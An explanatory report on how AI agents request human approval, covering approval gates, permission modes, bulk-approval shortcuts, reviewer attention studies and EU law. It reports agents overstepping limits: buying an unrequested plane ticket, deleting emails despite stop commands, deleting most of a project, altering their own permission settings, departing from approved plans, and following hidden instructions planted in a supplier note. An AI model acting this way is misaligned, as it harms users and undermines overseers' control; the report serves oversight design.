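# Authority boundaries for AI agents: keeping required human review from being skipped, bulk-approved or assumed

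## How AI agents ask for permission, and what a required review is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands), an email account or a payment system. Organisations now let agents send payments, change code and delete data, and rely on rules that require a person to approve some of these actions first. An agent's authority boundary is the line between what it may do alone and what a person must decide. A required review is a check that, under a rule, a person must make before a given kind of action takes effect.

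The idea of requiring human approval is older than most AI agent products. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, lists it among seven practices for keeping agents safe. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant for supplies to make a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The company running the assistant could have prevented it by blocking any action without explicit approval. At the time, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, but developers have since built many more tools for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. That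 count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of these tools take actions.

### One action, from proposal to effect

A language model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out actions. Some papers call it the runtime or the host. The harness sends the model the conversation and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that names one tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next call. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorisation system for agents, describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". Because the harness runs the calls, it can also hold or refuse them.

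In this invented example, a retailer's refund agent handles 400 requests a day. Company policy lets the agent settle refunds of up to $500 without human approval. On a typical day, 40 requests are above $500, and a person must approve each of them before any money moves.

A customer sends back a camera and asks for a $740 refund. The model calls a tool to look up the order, and the harness runs that call at once, since reading an order changes nothing. The model then writes a call to the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The harness compares the amount with the policy and holds the call at the approval gate, the point in the software where an action waits until someone approves or refuses it.

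*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes what a gate has to do while an action awaits approval. The gate saves the exact call, including the tool, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. It then sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that one action, while the agent carries on with other work. If the approver agrees, the software restores the saved call and runs it. If not, the agent receives a refusal with the approver's reason, which it can pass on to the customer. Saving the call matters because if the model rewrote it after the approval, the new call could carry a different amount or account, and the supervisor would not have approved that payment.

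### Allow, ask and deny

Harnesses commonly sort tool calls with three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule asks a person to approve it, and a deny rule blocks it. A call can match several rules, so the order of checking matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for all commands to Amazon's cloud also blocks a harmless listing command that an allow rule names. Likewise, a call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule still needs a person's approval.

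That is the right order for a required review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different order, in which the system applies deny rules, then allow rules, and sends whatever is left to a person. With that order, one broad allow rule covering the refund tool would let the $740 refund through before anyone saw it.

Above the rules sits a permission mode, which fixes how much runs without a question in a whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

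| Mode | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a classifier approves where auto mode is available |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| Auto | Everything, with a classifier checking in the background |
| Don't ask | Only tools that someone has approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything, apart from a few exceptions such as calls that match an ask rule |

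The "don't ask" and "bypass permissions" modes have similar names but nearly opposite effects. When manual mode would ask the user to approve an action, "don't ask" refuses the action and "bypass permissions" lets it run. An agent that never asks for permission may therefore be tightly restricted or almost unrestricted.

Vendors have been moving away from asking users before every action, partly because of approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate. In current versions of Claude Code, an interactive session starts in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, so a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to offer an "untrusted" policy that asked before any command outside a trusted set. According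 to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on a personal blog, OpenAI has removed it. The remaining policies are "never" and the default, "on-request", under which Codex asks only when it needs to go beyond its confined workspace.

A developer who builds a refund agent on Anthropic's toolkit has to decide where a person reviews the agent's tool calls. Anthropic documents six steps for each call: hooks (small programs that the developer writes), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and last a function of the developer's own, which might message a supervisor. That last function is the weakest place for a human check, though the most obvious, because an approval by the mode or by an allow rule ends the sequence before the function runs. Anthropic warns that checks placed there are then "silently bypassed". An ask rule takes effect before the mode does, and it sends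 the call to the function even in bypass mode. The `always_ask` setting for custom tools is weaker. It overrides every allow rule, but in auto, plan or bypass mode the harness can still approve the call before the function runs. Testing an agent only in manual mode would not reveal this difference.

### Which actions need a person

Asking a person before every action is impractical, so the usual approach is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, uses three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions carry medium risk and go ahead while an operator is kept informed. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for explicit human approval. AWS argues that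 uniform oversight either greatly slows routine work or lets a consequential decision go ahead without enough review.

AWS also specifies how the review should work. The reviewer should see a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the task. If the reviewer does not respond, the system should send the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which for a refund presumably means not issuing it. The system should log who decided, why and when.

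Other schemes are similar but classify actions differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires approval for sending any amount of money, but counts sending an email as recoverable, so the agent proceeds and the user can undo it. Treating email as recoverable is doubtful, since a sender can rarely recall an email once it has arrived. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), written for agents that run server clusters, has tiers called observe, propose and act. Direct changes to live systems need approval. Proposals, such as a suggested code change, go through automatically on the grounds that a human reviews the result. The propose tier therefore depends on that later review for its safety, but includes nothing to ensure that the review happens.

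Some harmless-looking actions belong in a high tier because they can change what the agent is allowed to do. The scientific platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets its agents edit files inside the user's project without asking, but they must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Its developers found that an agent with free access there could alter the file that holds its own permission settings.

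A refund can have little impact and still be hard to reverse. The retailer will struggle to recover even a $30 refund, so if it read "irreversible" strictly, a person would have to review all 400 of the refund agent's requests. The retailer instead bases review on the size of each refund. That is defensible, but a threshold on each refund doesn't limit the total. The 360 smaller requests could add up to $180,000 a day with no review, and a $900 refund that would need review could go through without it as two $450 refunds on the same order.

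### Ability, settings and authority

Three questions about an AI agent's action are easy to confuse: whether the agent can do it, whether the settings permit it, and whether someone entitled to decide authorised it.

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a constrained environment that determines which files Codex can change and whether its commands can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing those limits. By default, according to *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off and the operating system typically confines the agent to the current workspace. Neither control shows whether a person with the authority to decide on an action has done so.

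That last matter is authority, meaning permission granted by someone entitled to grant it. The refund agent's key to the payment system works for any amount, so the agent can pay the $740. Suppose a developer raises the threshold in the harness from $500 to $5,000 for a weekend test and forgets to change it back. The settings now permit the payment too. But the developer has no power to waive the company's refund policy, so nobody has authorised the payment, even though the log will show an ordinary permitted action. An authorised payment can also be blocked. If the finance director agrees to a refund by email but nobody enters the decision, the harness keeps holding the refund and the customer waits an extra afternoon.

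Permission settings and authorisation used to be more closely linked. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out the field's vocabulary in 1975, defined authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds authorisations and is accountable for their use. An entry in the access list was more or less the grant itself. An agent's settings may come from more places, including a project's configuration file, a click in the middle of a task, or the vendor. A business on Anthropic's enterprise plan that had never chosen a permission mode went from manual to auto in its interactive sessions when it updated the software. Its administrators could have turned auto mode off, but the boundary moved without them deciding anything about review.

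Credentials don't settle the matter either. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a specific request. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) argues that when an agent does something it can do but should not, the cause is missing authorisation rather than a badly aligned model. It proposes checking every call against a policy before the call runs. This keeps an agent within its settings but doesn't ensure that the settings match the authority it was given, because a policy engine applies whatever policy someone has written, including the weekend's $5,000 setting.

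A required review exists to involve someone with authority before an agent acts. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript", which a person must follow before gaining access and which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". The rule creates only the opportunity, so a supervisor can still press "approve" without exercising any judgment.

### Complete mediation and separation of duties

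Two older security principles help in judging whether an authority boundary will hold. One, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed in between. A standing permission, a saved rule that approves a class of future actions without asking again, is such a remembered result.

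For agents, Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at the tool call. The system checks each call instead of allowing everything under a broad credential issued at the start. But different calls can have the same effect, so a rule that covers one may miss another. Anthropic notes that a rule against `git push`, the command that publishes code to a shared repository, does not match the same command written as `git -C . push`, and that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The retailer has the same problem if its agent can also issue store credit or write directly to the payments database, because $740 can then leave the company without passing through the gate on the refund tool.

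The other principle is separation of duties, which means that whoever requests an action does not approve it. The US standards institute NIST defines it in its glossary entry *SoD* as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system on their own. For instance, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also prepare it. An organisation can enforce this with fixed roles that no one person may combine, or it can enforce it at the moment of action. Under the two-person rule, for example, any authorised user may act first, but a different authorised user must act second.

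Permission prompts in coding agents meet this standard only in part. The programmer who set the task usually answers the prompt, so it checks the agent but not the programmer. A supervisor approves the refund agent's proposals, but that same supervisor could tell the agent to refund a friend $740 and then approve the request. To prevent that, the gate must compare the approver with the person who started the request, so the harness must record both.

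## When everyone assumes that a person has checked

Separating the requester from the approver does little good if each relies on the other to check. Suppose the refund agent's $740 request reaches the supervisor with a green label reading "policy check passed". The software only compared the refund with the price of the order, but the supervisor assumes it also screened for fraud and approves the request. The developer who wrote the check had left fraud out because a supervisor would look at every large refund. Nobody has considered fraud, yet the log shows an automated check followed by a human approval.

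This is silent reliance, which means going ahead on the unstated assumption that a person has checked or will check, when nobody has confirmed it. In the example, the reliance is circular. The system passes the action on because a person will review it, and the person approves it because the system has presumably filtered out anything bad.

Silent reliance is easily confused with automation bias and approval fatigue, but it can occur without either. Automation bias is trusting a machine's output too much. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it leads reviewers to stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they miss the machine's mistakes. Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests. A well-rested supervisor who distrusts language models can still wrongly believe that a colleague in the fraud team has already checked a refund. Cutting the queue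 from 40 requests a day to four would relieve fatigue but would not correct that belief. A request that listed the status of each check, including "fraud: not checked", would correct it.

### How the circle forms

Some designs, such as the server-cluster scheme in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, count on a later human review, but reviewers can in turn rely on earlier automated checks or the agent's stated plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, and that an agent would do what its plan said.

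It is less clear whether an agent takes fewer precautions when its instructions mention a reviewer. The nearest evidence is in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared single agents with teams of agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With two less capable models, the gaps were about one and five points.

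Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did discover this. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Combining a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, reliably closed the gap, but adding reviewers who had to approve each coder's work did not. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap less well. All the models came from Anthropic. The agents were also leaving work to other agents rather than to a person, so these results are indirect evidence that agents leave checking to people.

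### Does approving every action put a person in control?

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because ChatGPT asks for permission before taking consequential actions. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, treat this as the standard promise of human oversight. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The person sees what the action will really do.
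2. The person understands it well enough to judge it.
3. The person is paying attention when the request arrives.
4. The person is free to refuse, and a refusal stops the action.

The conclusion follows only if all four conditions hold for the same action. Passi and Singh list similar conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They found that makers of agents concentrate on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

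### Seeing and understanding the effect

An approval prompt often shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 problem reports the paper examined.

Even a complete description of one action can mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending it would break the user's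 rule only because the agent copied the raw rows into it several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned each volunteer to one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
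| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis was exploratory. Still, a better prompt seems to add little review time. For the refund supervisor, 17 extra seconds on each of 40 requests comes to about 11 minutes a day. More troubling, reviewers who had all the relevant facts arranged around the consequence still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

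The same difficulty affects any long series of approvals. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record of 47 approved steps that doesn't show where they lead. A person has authorised every step without anyone authorising the outcome.

A reviewer who sees everything may still lack the time or expertise to judge it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which researchers asked a system of five agents which two US presidents were born farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh also studied a biology laboratory where an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies but used only one fly's data. By luck, its answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists noticed the error only when they went through the agent's steps, and they needed to know the proper method to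 recognize it.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily spotted defects that caused a visible failure, but when the faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect and still felt highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it.

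### Paying attention: the test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a test of whether people read what they approve. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

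Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

A common plan is to keep a person behind the classifier to catch what it misses. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had caught 6 of those, so adding the testers would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Reviewers who saw only a handful of requests might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

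Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and some may not have understood the command. Others may have assumed that whoever set up the test environment had made it safe, which would be silent reliance. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

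The figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to justify a change to it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer with a real database at stake might read more carefully. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also does not say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

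In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier had missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

Reviewers did better in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the group that relied on human approval accepted 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that prompts showed them, refusing about 60%. With the plainest prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests. They probably did better than Anthropic's testers because half of the requests were unsafe and they had nothing to do but review,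 whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad prompt in the middle of other work. Everyday approval is more like the testers' situation, but the 13.6% result comes from one set of conditions and should not be read as a general rate for human review.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026. Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one of the supervisor's 40 requests is bad, a perfect reviewer approves the other 39, or 97.5%. A reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%, and on most days nobody could tell the two reviewers apart. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad, and the swapped prompt provided that knowledge. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful either,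 since the mix of users or prompts may have changed.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so reflexive approval isn't inevitable. But this rate doesn't show that reviewing plans would catch more dangerous actions. A user may reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach, whereas most single commands give no reason to object. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user has approved it.

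### Being free to refuse

A supervisor whose manager counts refunds per hour can press "refuse", but each refusal takes time, and the supervisor may have to defend it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent. Passi and Singh argue that organisations often make users responsible for an agent without giving them the authority or resources to supervise it. Such users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they were badly placed to prevent.

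A refusal must also have an effect. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Huang describes a worse case, in which a researcher at Meta asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she shut the process down by hand. Her commands were only more text for the model to process. Refusing a call at an approval gate in the harness would have stopped that call, whatever the model did next.

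### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people get worse at reviewing the longer they do it. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation, and so is least prepared on the rare occasion when the machine fails. An agent's user is in the same position, and the agent also produces steps faster than anyone can follow.

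They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of the results. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could favour confident, simplified summaries, which would make the next review even shallower.

This position paper draws together research on automation and on AI-assisted writing and coding. It does not follow reviewers of agents over months to measure their skill. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task. The findings plausibly extend to people who oversee AI, but this still needs testing.

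The best reply is that people check less because they have decided it is not worth the effort, and can start again when it is. Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues with 12 regular AI users give this some support. The interviewees checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. One called the issue "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". On this view, people still know how to check, and skipping the review of a throwaway script is sensible. Mitchell and colleagues answer a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

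The reply works for low-stakes tasks, but it assumes that people can tell when they need to look harder. The programming experiment is evidence against that, because participants stayed confident while missing defects with no outward sign. Some interviewees also recognised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, and one said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". The fall in refusals within Anthropic's sessions doesn't support either side, because skills do not decay over 50 prompts. It is reasonable to worry that people who review agents will suffer a lasting loss of skill, but there is little direct evidence of it. Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which is easy enough to adopt anyway. For example, the refund supervisor could settle a few claims a week from the original documents.

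### What the law counts as a human decision

Under European law, some rights depend on whether a person was involved enough in a decision for it to count as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

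Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision would still be "solely" automated if an employee simply approved whatever the system recommended. Human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

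That gap resembles circular reliance, because each organisation can say the other is responsible. By analogy, if a bank employee nearly always follows an agent's recommendation to refuse a loan, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. But the ruling concerned credit scores, so courts would have to extend it to agents. Article 22 is also narrow. It would not cover an agent that deletes a company's database, and it is doubtful whether refusing a $740 refund affects a customer significantly enough for it to apply.

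Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address understanding and freedom to refuse fairly directly. Attention is harder to legislate for, because a reviewer can understand automation bias and still approve an output without checking it.

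Huang complains that Article 14 never specifies the level at which oversight must operate, so a company might comply by having someone approve each step while nobody considers the outcome. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the amount of oversight should depend on the risk of each action. For example, a credit score close to the cut-off would need closer review than one far from it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A second confirmation adds little protection if that person relies on the first. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

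These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring and remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018.

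## Approving many actions at once

A supervisor who approves the $740 refund has at least seen that request. At the end of a busy day, with 31 requests in the queue, the same supervisor might tick one box to approve them all. That box is a bulk acceptance path, which is any feature that lets one human act approve many actions, including future ones. Some of these features cover a list already on the screen, while others cover actions the agent has not yet proposed, which nobody could review at the time of approval.

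| Feature | What the person sees | What the person authorises |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-all button | A list of waiting actions, or just a count | Every action on the list, opened or not |
| "Don't ask again" | One action and a description of similar ones | Every later action that matches the saved rule |
| Broad allow rule | A short pattern in a settings file | Every command that fits the pattern |
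| Mode that never asks | A warning, sometimes only the first time | Nearly everything the agent does |
| Approval of a plan | A description of the intended steps | Whatever the agent does while carrying them out |
| Timeout counted as consent | Possibly nothing | Whatever was waiting for an answer |

### From one click to a standing rule

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests. The user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. According to Anthropic, this saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. But approval for editing files lapses when the session ends.

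Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. This is a sensible precaution, but commands such as `npm test` and `python3 setup.py` don't show what code they will run. An agent that can edit the project can usually change the test script, so a user who reads the current tests and saves a rule for `npm test` also approves any later version of them.

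Other prompts offer to stop asking, but only under a rule that is too broad. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex wrapped the edit in a longer script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which would have let it edit any file with that command. The user had to accept this overly broad rule or keep answering prompts. A rule for the exact script would have been too narrow to help, since that script would probably never recur.

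Users can also write their own allow rules, and small differences in wording can change how much a rule permits. In Claude Code, `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while `git *` allows every command in Git, the program that stores that history. The asterisk in `git * main` also covers an option that makes Git run another program, although the rule appears to concern only one branch of the code. Claude Code warns about such rules at startup. When a team shares its permission settings through the repository, one developer's broad rule approves actions for colleagues who never saw a prompt.

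A permission mode can approve even more actions at once. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session with bypass mode enabled, they see a warning and a prompt to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Claude Code records the acceptance and skips the warning in later sessions. Anthropic's documentation shows that "accept edits" mode allows more than its name suggests, because the agent can also delete and move files inside the working directory without asking.

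People can even approve actions in bulk by accident. In earlier versions of Claude Code, if a user started typing a comment on a file prompt and then pressed Shift+Tab, they approved that action for the rest of the session. The software then discarded the comment, which might have been the user's reason for refusing.

### Approving a plan, or saying nothing

Reviewing a plan takes less time than reviewing every step, and people seem willing to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But approving a plan often also decides how closely anyone will check the agent's work. Claude Code's approval prompt lets the user choose between having the plan carried out in auto mode and approving each edit by hand. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, the first option switches to bypass mode instead.

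A plan also leaves details for the agent to settle. Suppose the refund agent proposes to "refund every customer affected by the faulty camera". The supervisor agrees without seeing a list of customers, thinking there are about ten. The agent decides that 60 are affected and pays each of them $740, or $44,400 in total.

The agent may not follow the plan either. In *Plans not being executed faithfully in auto mode*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that the agent skipped the first step of a plan, which was to reproduce a bug, and went straight to the fix. This is one user's account of a fault they could not reliably reproduce, so it doesn't show how often agents depart from plans.

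Some products proceed with a plan even if the user never responds. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a help page for its coding agent Jules, a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away, so "there is no need to babysit". Cognition says its coding agent, Devin, waits thirty seconds by default before proceeding with its plan, though users can change the wait or click "Wait for my approval". Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took about thirty seconds to judge a single request when they had all the facts.

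When no person reviews a plan made by Jules, Google's coding agent, a second agent critiques and refines it before Jules runs any code (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026). Google reports that this reduced the task failure rate by 9.5%. That is useful, but an agent can succeed at a task that the user would have rejected.

A coding agent whose work someone will review later may do little harm by proceeding after a timeout. But a refund agent should refuse the refund when nobody answers, because if it treated silence as consent, it would pay the $740 whenever the supervisor was away. In auto and bypass modes, Claude Code's terminal prompt for deleting certain critical folders, such as the user's home directory, has a two-minute countdown. Anthropic says that if the countdown runs out, the software denies the command and the agent carries on with other work.

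Treating a timeout as a refusal is safe only if refusing leaves the agent more restricted. Cursor asks for approval when its agent wants to switch modes, including into Plan mode, where it should plan before changing anything. According to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, these requests expire after 15 seconds. If that happens while the user is in another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, even though the user never answered, and the agent doesn't enter the more careful mode.

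### How common the shortcuts are

Anthropic published figures on Claude Code's settings as of June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Of active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

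Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of only those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had a very broad one. Very broad rules were common either way, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

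By a wider measure, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is less useful for judging risk because it includes people who saved a rule for one harmless command as well as people who turned off almost every check. Some bypass-mode sessions probably also ran in isolated environments, where Anthropic recommends using the mode. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason for caution here too. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broadest allow rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

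*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows the damage these shortcuts can do. It examined 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 agent harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 described demonstrated attacks and 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers identified causes in the model, the harness and the user's review, and a single report could have several causes.

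User review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by turning on a mode with no approval prompts. The 105 also include the 31 reports of uninformative prompts mentioned earlier. Since 80 and 31 add up to 111, at least six reports involved both.

One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had only the duplicates in mind, but the setting applied to every later deletion.

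These counts don't show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, because people rarely report sessions in which agents ran with it and caused no damage. User review also wasn't the most common factor. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218, partly because its filters missed harmful commands. The researchers argue that users turn to automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

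### An experiment with rules written in advance

One compromise is to let people decide in advance which kinds of action need their approval. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

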